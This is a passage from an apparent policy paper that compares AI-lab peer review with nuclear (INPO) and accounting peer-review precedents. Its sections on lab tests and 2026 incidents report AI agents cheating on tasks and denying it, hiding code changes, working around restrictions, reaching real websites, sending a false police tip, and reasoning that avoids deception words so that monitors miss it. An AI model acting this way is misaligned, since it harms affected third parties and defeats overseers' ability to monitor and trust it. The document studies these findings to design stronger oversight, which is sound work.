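A related measure, the capability factor, excludes production lost for reasons beyond the plant's control. INPO also reports that safety systems have become measurably more reliable and more often available, but gives no figure. The NRC's ratings are also favorable. It put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

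These figures can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there is no similar comparison group. Other changes could also explain some of the improvement. The NRC changed its own regulation after Three Mile Island, and utilities replaced worn equipment such as steam generators. Mergers also put more plants under experienced owners; INPO had 27 members in 2007 and has 22 now.

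Operators also had a commercial reason to improve. Raising output from 63 to 91 percent of the maximum gives a plant 44 percent more electricity to sell. Many of the things that make a plant safer, such as good maintenance and fewer operator errors, also make it more profitable. AI developers have this incentive for some safeguards, but not when safety means delaying a release.

INPO's work on electrical generators offers slightly better evidence than the overall trend. Generator failures that cut output or prolonged a shutdown doubled between 1999 and 2003, and INPO began special visits in 2004. By 2007 the trend in these failures had stabilized. INPO later suspended the visits, then resumed monitoring in 2016 after reliability problems increased. We would expect this sequence if the visits helped. But INPO starts such programs when failures are unusually common, and in some of those cases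 failures would have declined anyway.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded the steel, which was more than six inches thick. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, still contained the reactor's high-pressure water. In 2004 GAO, Congress's audit office, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

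Engineers had found similar cracks at a French reactor in 1991. In 1993 the American industry concluded that routine inspections would reveal any acid damage long before it became dangerous, and the NRC agreed. Experiments had shown that the acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year, but few NRC staff knew of these results.

In 2001, after another plant found severe cracking, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant's spring refueling shutdown. The NRC prepared an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until February 16, 2002.

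The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to learn from earlier leaks. It criticized the NRC for accepting the industry's analysis without independently checking key assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* points out that Davis-Besse had a perfect set of green marks in the NRC's public ratings in the quarter when workers found the hole.

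The acid corroded the lid over several years, and INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so its teams probably visited at least once during that time. INPO later called the event a defining moment for the industry. It had managers at every plant study the case, and in 2003 it began detailed visits to look for this kind of corrosion.

A second inspector is much less valuable if it relies on the first one's assumptions. Suppose that peers and a public agency each miss one serious defect in five. Only one in 25 will get past both if their mistakes are independent, but as many as one in five could if both rely on the same faulty analysis. An AI agency that only read the industry body's test reports could miss the same defects as the industry body. To get the benefit of two inspections, it would have to run some tests that the developers didn't design.

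### Which conditions AI developers meet

INPO worked under conditions that helped operators cooperate and made criticism harder for them to ignore. Frontier developers clearly meet only one of the seven conditions in the table and partly meet two others.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few members, with enough money and expertise | Yes | Yes |
| One company's accident threatens the rest | Yes | Partly; a catastrophe would, but an ordinary incident may help rivals |
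| Little competition for customers | Yes, when INPO began | No |
| Mature technology | Yes, with few reactor designs | No |
| Safer operation usually earns more | Yes | Only for some safeguards |
| A shared insurer | Yes | No, only a proposal |
| A strong specialist regulator | Yes | No |

Competition may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Most utilities were regional monopolies when INPO began, and INPO reports that they kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors. But they had already been sharing it for years, and few customers choose an electricity supplier by how well it maintains its plants.

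Newer reactor companies resemble AI developers more closely, because they compete on their designs. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that these companies understandably want to protect their intellectual property (*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements just to talk with some of them. *Changing Business as Usual* recommended a body similar to INPO for offshore drilling and predicted the same difficulty there.

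The immaturity of AI is a harder problem. An experienced reactor operator knows what a well-run control room looks like, but no AI developer has a fully reliable way to align or monitor its models. A rival's engineer might approve a weak safeguard because everyone in the field trusts it, just as nuclear engineers once trusted routine inspections to catch acid damage. INPO-style visits would therefore work best where good practice is already fairly settled, such as in protecting models from theft, restricting staff access and following up incidents.

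*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes an AI insurer. Such an insurer would have a harder job than NEIL, which mainly covers nuclear operators' own plants, because it would have to price harm to outsiders with few past losses to go by. Federal law separately limits what nuclear operators owe to others after an accident.

The lack of an AI regulator matters most. At Peach Bottom, the company knew whose approval it needed. CAISI can't license an AI developer or close it down, and developers can't tell in advance which safety failures would lead the government to repeat its restrictions of June 2026.

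The NRC is reconsidering its routine reactor inspections under a 2024 law and a later executive order, so the nuclear industry may soon provide better evidence of how much INPO can do with less government inspection. Place told Gallier that the executive orders had not changed INPO's relationship with the NRC. If the NRC inspects less and plant performance does not decline, the case for peer supervision with a weaker government backstop will be stronger.

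### Secret reports and candid operators

INPO shares its detailed reports with the inspected utility and the insurer, but not with the public. It also expects members to keep its documents out of lawsuits. The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times criticized both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants without enough rigor, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Secrecy makes these criticisms hard to answer, because outsiders can't compare INPO's grades with what later went wrong.

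INPO replies that its evaluators depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who would say less if their words might appear in a newspaper or a courtroom. This is plausible and fits Braithwaite's finding that drug company employees volunteered nothing to government inspectors. But nobody has compared secret and public versions of the same inspection. Despite the secrecy, senior managers at Peach Bottom played down the problems to INPO and the industry panel, and at first withheld their own investigation. Pate's letter became public only because the company passed it to the NRC, whose copy carries a stamp from a Freedom of Information Act request.

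Secrecy also harms the public less in nuclear power than it would in AI, because anyone can read the NRC's separate, though imperfect, assessment of each reactor. If an AI industry body kept its reports secret and no agency published its own, the public would have to rely on what developers chose to disclose. Removing names from lessons would protect developers less than it protects nuclear plants. If the body had a dozen members, most readers could guess which company had the incident.

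An AI scheme could protect candor without keeping everything secret. It could keep interview notes, employees' names, and details that would help attackers or competitors confidential. The supervising agency would automatically receive every grade and a report of any serious defect the developer had not fixed by a set date, so reviewers wouldn't have to decide whether to report a competitor. The agency could then publish its own verdict on each developer, based partly on tests it had run itself.

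INPO already accepts more outside control in accrediting plants' training programs than in its other work. A separate board makes the accreditation decisions, and at least three of the five members who hear each case must come from outside the utilities. The NRC is allowed to watch the board's sessions. A similar panel could grade AI developers after hearing from the peer reviewers, who could then describe a rival's weaknesses without also having to decide its grade.

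## Keeping reviews honest among a few large firms: the auditors' record

American accounting firms reviewed the quality of one another's audits from the late 1970s until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. They competed for the same clients, whereas nuclear operators had little reason to fear losing customers to one another when INPO began. By the end of the peer-review period, five accounting firms were much larger than the rest, which makes accounting the closest precedent for a handful of AI developers reviewing one another.

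### How one firm reviewed another

After a series of audit failures in the 1970s, Congress considered regulating auditors more closely. The profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 by setting up its own program. According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), about 1,200 firms belonged to it, including virtually all those that audited public companies. Each firm underwent a review every three years. The Public Oversight Board, whose five members came from business and public life, monitored the reviews and was funded by the firms' dues.

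The firm under review usually chose its reviewer. It could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, use an association of accounting firms, or pick another firm itself. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, examined 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, and in 914 of them the firm had picked another firm. The AICPA prohibited two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no violations.

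Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the files in which auditors record their work, to judge whether the firm had a sound system of quality control and followed it. They did not examine any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

The reviewer could give one of four opinions: clean if there were no significant weaknesses, "unmodified" with a list of weaknesses if they were significant but not serious, modified if they were serious, and adverse if they were very serious. An AICPA committee considered every report and could order corrections. Between 1978 and mid-2001 it told firms 137 times to hire an outside consultant, for example to check financial statements before the firm issued its opinion on them.

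The AICPA published the opinions, and from December 2001 anyone could read them on its website. Hilary and Lennox cite a survey in which 28 percent of audit committees, the company directors who oversee the auditor, had looked at an audit firm's peer review before hiring the firm.

### Few bad grades

Reviewers often listed faults but seldom failed a firm. Although 55 percent of all the reviews disclosed at least one significant weakness, only 34 of the 1,001 opinions were modified and seven were adverse.

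The Public Oversight Board reports that PricewaterhouseCoopers, Arthur Andersen and Ernst & Young all received unmodified opinions in their latest peer reviews, each with a letter of comments. *Peer review*, an Accounting Today column by former AICPA vice president Eli Mason, adds that KPMG received an unmodified opinion in December 2002. Mason lists scandals involving these firms' clients and asks whether the reviews were a mockery.

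Four unmodified opinions are not enough to prove leniency. If each firm had the sample's average 4.1 percent chance of a modified or adverse opinion, all four would receive unmodified opinions about 85 percent of the time. If five AI developers were each reviewed every three years, the same rate would produce one modified or adverse opinion in about 15 years, so outsiders could wait a long time to learn whether the reviewers were honest.

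More direct evidence came from SEC staff, who studied peer reviews of the five largest firms. The staff often found what they considered major mistakes, which were often ignored in the final assessments, according to CNN (2002), citing The Wall Street Journal. Ernst & Young did give a modified opinion to McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller national firm, because of poor checks in practices that McGladrey had recently taken over. A large firm could criticize a smaller one at little risk, though one case doesn't establish a pattern.

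### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. It reviewed the firm again in 2001, covering 240 audits for the year ended August 31, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. That November, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings, Andersen's client Enron announced that it would restate four years of audited accounts.

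Deloitte extended its review to a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which handled Enron and had not been in the original selection. It also checked Andersen's policies and training on the kinds of transaction that Enron was correcting. But it did not examine the Enron audits, because Andersen was now being sued over them.

Deloitte presented the results of its review of Andersen in December, the month Enron filed for bankruptcy, and gave an unmodified opinion. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte criticized some of Andersen's documentation and its communications with audit committees. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the result.

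Deloitte cleared Andersen after Enron's troubles became public, and with those troubles in mind. CNN reported that Andersen received the review on August 31, which would wrongly imply that Deloitte finished before the troubles became public.

The opinion may still have been accurate, because it concerned Andersen's system of quality control, and the program's rules stated that an unmodified opinion gave no assurance about any individual audit. The larger fault was the rule that kept reviewers from seeing the most revealing file. A separate AICPA committee investigated alleged audit failures, but it didn't meet the people who had done the audit and only occasionally read their working papers.

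An AI scheme that copied this rule would have the same gap. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, so a peer reviewer could not examine that incident, even though it most needs explaining. To close the gap, the law would need to give reviewers access to incidents in litigation. Developers would resist unless the law also stopped plaintiffs from using what the reviewers wrote. That protection would need to leave the underlying company records available to courts.

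### Whether the reviews contained information

Critics thought the opinions were worthless. Hilary and Lennox tested this by counting the public companies each firm gained and lost as clients in the 12 months after its review. They excluded Andersen and any clients whose auditor had resigned.

| Opinion | Number of firms | Average net change in clients | Share of firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
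| Clean | 453 | +3.5 percent | 6 percent |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3 percent | 14 percent |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8 percent | 29 percent |

The pattern held after the researchers controlled for a firm's size, pending lawsuits and earlier gains and losses of clients. Opinions were not significantly linked to client gains and losses in the year before the review, which suggests that clients were responding to the opinion rather than to the firm's existing reputation. Gains and losses were also linked to weaknesses that clients could not have observed, but not to weaknesses they could have observed.

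This is good evidence that clients found the opinions informative, but it comes mostly from small firms. The median firm had 25 staff and one public company as a client, and only seven of the 1,001 were national firms. A company dissatisfied with a small auditor had hundreds of others to choose from. If there were only five AI developers, a dissatisfied customer would have four alternatives, and might not care about a weakness that endangered only other people.

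By contrast, *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* finds no evidence that peer reviews distinguished good auditors from bad. It compares the reviewers' opinions with several signs of poor auditing, such as later restatements and clients whose earnings only just met analysts' forecasts. Hilary and Lennox had found that firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients in trouble with the SEC for misleading accounts, but they acknowledged that the SEC might have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate. Clients evidently trusted the reviews, but it is less certain that they were right to do so.

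### Public inspectors take over

The Public Oversight Board was easy to obstruct because the firms paid for it. In January 2000 an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers disclosed more than 8,000 violations of the rules that keep auditors financially independent of their clients. The SEC had already asked the board to examine whether other firms were breaking those rules. In May the AICPA section that ran the program refused to pay for the work. The board then agreed to a more limited review, but by January 2002 it still hadn't received documents it had requested from the firms the previous July. It disbanded that May, partly for this reason and partly because the SEC had planned a replacement without consulting it.

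Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) that July, with its own inspectors. Its first limited inspections, in 2003, found faults at all four remaining large firms. Compliance Week reported poor documentation and departures from accounting rules, some of which the firms' clients had to correct. Peer reviewers had listed weaknesses too, so these findings alone don't show that the new inspectors were stricter.

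But outsiders knew less about audit firms under the new system, according to Lennox and Pittman's *Auditing the auditors* (2010). They found that clients did not treat the PCAOB's reports as a useful signal of quality. According to CFO magazine's account of an earlier draft, which covered 483 inspection reports, negative reports did not reduce a firm's market share. Peer reviews had been informative mainly about matters that the new inspectors kept confidential. Under the 2002 law, the PCAOB could publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm failed to fix them within 12 months.

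That conclusion is about publication, and an inspection can improve a firm's work without informing its clients. The draft credited the PCAOB with a "remedial role", and *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that the PCAOB's reports, unlike peer reviews, distinguished better auditors from worse ones. But the size of any improvement is hard to measure. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* notes that inspectors did not select audits at random, and that auditors often saw adverse findings as differences of professional judgment. In 2023 the PCAOB still called the state of the industry "completely unacceptable", as Shin (2023) reported in *22 years after the $63 billion Enron collapse, a key audit review...* Public inspection had not solved the problem, although a stricter inspector will also report more faults.

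Peer review and PCAOB inspection worked best together. Lennox and Pittman found that the PCAOB used peer reviews to identify weaker firms for its first full round of inspections. Many firms then left the peer review program. If a public agency begins inspecting AI developers, the law should keep peer review compulsory, or the agency may lose one of its best sources of leads.

### Why a reviewer goes easy

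A developer has a reason to be lenient if the company it is reviewing will later review it. In a hypothetical example, a critical report costs the developer that receives it $500 million in delays, while writing an honest one is worth $50 million to the reviewer through its reputation and a lower risk of penalties. If the two developers swap roles next time, and there is an even chance that the criticized one retaliates with a harsh report, the reviewer's expected loss from retaliation is $250 million, five times what it gains by being honest. The reviewer will therefore overlook the fault, even if the two companies never discuss it.

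Hilary and Lennox found that audit firms that reviewed other firms received better opinions in their own reviews. This is consistent with firms going easy on one another, but it may have an innocent explanation. According to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), only firms that had passed their own review were allowed to review others.

The AICPA's ban on reciprocal reviews prevents a direct exchange of favors. Five AI developers could follow the same rule and still have two permitted reviewers each, because they form ten pairs and each pair can be used in one direction. But the ban doesn't prevent a shared habit of leniency, since all five will be reviewed and each benefits if the usual standard is low.

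### Remedies in a group of five

Random assignment prevents a developer from choosing a friendly reviewer. It also makes retaliation less likely, though a group of five is too small to get the full benefit. In the example, the criticized developer has a one in four chance of being assigned to review its critic next time, so the expected loss from honesty falls to $62.5 million, still more than the $50 million gain. Among a dozen developers, the chance would be one in 11 and the expected loss about $23 million, less than the gain.

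Drawing a review team from several firms makes it harder to know whom to blame for a bad report, but the evidence from accounting suggests that who appoints the team matters more. Both AICPA and association teams drew members from several firms, yet the teams the AICPA appointed were significantly more critical. Reviews by a single firm did not differ significantly from those by association teams. This evidence is weak because there were only 14 AICPA reviews. If there were five AI developers, a public agency could review one of them by appointing a team with engineers from two rivals and a leader from neither. Using all four rivals would spread the blame further but expose the reviewed developer's secrets to every competitor.

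Publishing reviews gives honest reviewers some support, because a later accident would embarrass whoever had approved the model. It also makes a bad report more damaging to the developer under review, which increases the temptation to trade favors. Publishing is therefore safer once someone other than that developer appoints the reviewer. An AI agency should publish its verdict at once, because the PCAOB's 12-month delay would be far too long for models that developers replace so often.

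Re-inspection by a public body is the most important remedy because it can reveal leniency even if all five developers are lenient. In the Andersen case, oversight staff attended meetings and read Deloitte's papers, but the review they were overseeing left out the Enron audits. An AI agency should therefore examine files that the peer reviewers did not choose, as well as run its own tests. With only five developers, it could repeat part of every review.

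The Public Oversight Board reached a similar view before it closed. It proposed that an independent institute's own employees review the largest firms every year, with no limits on what they could examine. Peers would continue to review the smaller firms, but the institute would choose and pay the reviewers. The AICPA had earlier rejected a milder proposal to make the board, instead of the reviewed firm, the reviewer's main client. AI developers might well resist the same change, so the law should require it from the start.

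### When the reviewer wants to hurt a rival

Reviewers can also be too harsh. If a model would earn $2 billion in its first three months, a reviewer who drags out the work for a month costs the developer about $670 million, and some of the model's potential customers may go to the reviewer's employer instead. Fear of retaliation discourages this kind of sabotage, so remedies that weaken retaliation could encourage it.

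Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers were more critical of firms they competed with, which they defined as national firms or firms within a set distance of each other. They worried less about unfair criticism from competitors than about clients being misled by clean opinions from reviewers who were not competitors. They read every reply from the reviewed firms and found none that disputed the findings, which suggests that the faults were real. But most of these firms had picked their own reviewers and could avoid one they thought malicious. Five AI developers with randomly assigned reviewers would not have that protection.

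A developer could instead be allowed to reject one of its four possible reviewers, for a stated reason. The agency would finish any review that missed a fixed deadline. A reviewer that reported a dangerous capability would have to supply a test that the agency could repeat within days, and the model would stay off the market during that time.

The agency's repeat tests would also give it a record of each reviewer's missed defects and false alarms. It could penalize both equally, so that a developer would risk as much by inventing a fault in a rival's model as by hiding one.

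## Testing rivals' AI models and reporting incidents: what the labs have done

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published their results at the same time. The accounting profession had banned this kind of reciprocal arrangement.

### The joint evaluation of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on models the other had released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers send requests to a model from their own software. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model, because these would have interfered with the tests.

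In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to keep a password secret while a simulated user tried to trick it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores. On factual questions without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more mistakes. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios that tempted a model to deceive, 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

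The Claude models scored somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. But OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. A hostile reviewer could have published the scores without that explanation.

Anthropic was similarly fair to OpenAI. Its summary of results, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reports that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions tested. The other three OpenAI models did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly in how readily they cooperated with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that this included giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a severely misaligned model.

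Both reviewers were therefore willing to praise a rival and publish its faults, but little was at stake. A bad result could not have delayed a release, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out.

Neither company could examine the other's unreleased models, training methods or internal use of AI. OpenAI had also developed almost all its deception scenarios against its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. In another test, a model acting as a math tutor had to avoid giving away the answer. To make the comparison fairer to Claude, OpenAI left out a type of instruction that its own customers can use but Anthropic's can't. With that instruction, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98, so leaving it out understated how well OpenAI's models work in practice.

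OpenAI noticed that Anthropic's Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying in its reasoning, even when it went on to deceive. Anthropic might have overlooked this. It would make Opus 4 harder to monitor, because a monitor looks for signs of trouble in the reasoning these models write out before answering. When OpenAI's o3 planned to lie, its reasoning usually made the plan explicit.

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, following a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A peer review scheme can't depend on access that the company under review is free to withdraw.

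### Cross-company tests since then

Most later tests have been one-sided or gone through a third party. A July 2026 article on Anthropic's alignment blog presents cases of AI agents altering records and hiding changes to code. It follows tests of models from across the industry in invented scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. A company can run such tests on a rival's released models without special cooperation from the rival.

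METR, the evaluation organization that Amodei named in his pacing plan, has come closest to reviewing the whole industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. The four competitors did not have to show one another their models. METR tested internal models, read their reasoning, examined non-public evidence and then wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's account, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

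Government testers have had similar access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the model's cybersecurity filters turned off. In July 2026 AISI had also reported on five frontier models that it gave cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

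### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could let someone get around a model's safeguards, new capabilities that could cause serious harm, and threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model. Members exchange this information in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning led anyone to act differently.

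The incidents of 2026 give little sign that it did. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all members of the Forum, got into outside systems during tests between January and early August. But the first of these incidents went unnoticed for months, so the company involved couldn't have warned the others during that time.

Public disclosure has had a more visible effect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites incidents at all three companies and one in AISI's own testing, then describes how the institute checked the new model for the same behavior. The model attempted unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI's use of the earlier incidents is evidence that disclosure changed what it tested for, but not that disclosure changed a rival developer's conduct.

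METR also maintains a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It has 44 entries, and 25 of them involve both overstepping the task and deception. An industry body could turn such cases into tests for every member. It shouldn't use the number of entries to rank developers, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

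### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the search missed because it left out a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering files to give to METR.

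Preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to the evidence of the January incident, which METR itself didn't find. A peer lab that asked for the same files every three months would probably have had the same effect by the spring.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A peer could have discovered the connection before the tests began by trying to open an outside website from the test environment, without reading any transcripts.

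After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work, so any reviewer would have to rely on AI for most of the review. But using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude risks missing whatever Claude tends to overlook. A second search with another developer's model would help, but Anthropic would have to either send its transcripts to a competitor or run an open model itself.

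The larger search found no other case of similar or worse severity. But in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The two reports are compatible because Anthropic judged that the later cases had minimal impact, though the company itself decided what counted as severe.

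In one of the October cases, a Claude model had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. A peer who visited once or twice a year would probably not have found it sooner. An automatic alert whenever a model under test submitted a form to a real website could have caught the tip the same day, and a peer could have asked beforehand whether Anthropic had one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has built a system that detects when a model unexpectedly gains internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person.

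OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents accessed US government sites. A website's operator may see unusual visits without knowing that an AI agent made them. The agent's developer can match the visits to its own records, but a rival could do so only with access to those records. Governments have begun to demand incident reports and plan investigations, but both take place after an incident has happened.

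Another of Anthropic's failures lasted even longer. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a system that screens for misuse. The gap led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If the gap affected ordinary customers' requests, a rival with an API account could have found it by regularly sending test questions, but if it affected only internal use, an outsider would have needed Anthropic's monitoring records.

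Outside testers make mistakes too. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organizations during AISI's own tests. For its later work on GPT-6 Astra, AISI simulated every action, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. Peer review would mean more tests with safeguards off, and reviewers would need to take the same precaution.

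### What METR learned from better access

Anthropic publishes long risk reports in which it argues that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is low. METR has reviewed several of these arguments, with increasing access to the evidence.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI taking over research and development. It agreed, based partly on its own tests of the model, that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about what the model could do. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

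In October METR gave its view of the risk that models would act against human intentions, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was again that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

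The reviewers worked from the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But anyone who read only the public version, including a peer reviewer, would have trusted the monitoring too much.

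This review was fairly light. METR saw no internal records beyond the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

METR had much better access for its next review. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026).

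METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, drew on a private version of the risk report and extensive other data that Anthropic shared. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to METR's findings. An industry body should adopt the same disclosure rule so that readers know when a reviewer's published reasons are incomplete.

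The November review appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, but Hassabis's plan would give reviewers at most 30 days before a release. An embedded team could work faster if it followed a model throughout training instead of waiting for the developer to finish a report.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

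METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it. Still, in all three reviews it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the overall level of risk. This is consistent with the risk being low, but also with METR being reluctant to reject a company's main conclusion. Making embedded evaluators a condition of membership in an industry body would address the problem of revocable access, but evaluators who shared offices and friends with the people they were reviewing would still not be independent.

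### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

Outsiders can still learn a lot without special access. In December the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

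| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

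Scores vary more among Google's three models than between most of the companies, so a peer review should grade models individually. Average scores also don't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A model that cheated occasionally in all 25 could get the same score, but its developer would have a different problem to fix.

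Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, as Hassabis's proposed body would, and it doesn't need a developer's permission to publish. A peer scheme could use such results to decide which models to examine first. But the comparison covers only released models, so it would miss any that a developer uses only internally. On July 15, the date covered by Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model overall was one of these.

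### What a reviewer must be able to see

The tests and incidents suggest that a useful review needs access to five kinds of material, some of which a developer would refuse to show a competitor.

| Material | Why the reviewer needs it | What a rival could learn | Who could examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models with some safeguards relaxed | To test how the model itself behaves | Little that a customer couldn't | A rival, as in 2025 |
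| Unreleased models and their reasoning | To find dangers before release | New capabilities, launch timing and material for training its own models | A neutral evaluator or government tester |
| Records of internal use | To check how much freedom agents have inside the company | Research plans and methods | An embedded evaluator |
| Incident logs and transcripts | To find what the company missed or considered minor | Unpublished research and perhaps customers' data | An embedded evaluator, with edited accounts for rivals |
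| Monitoring records | To see which activity nobody watches and what the monitors miss | Weak points that it or an attacker could exploit | An embedded evaluator and a few vetted engineers from rivals |

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among other disclosures, an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Incidents involving such agents might not appear in an incident log, so a reviewer would also need records showing what was and wasn't monitored.

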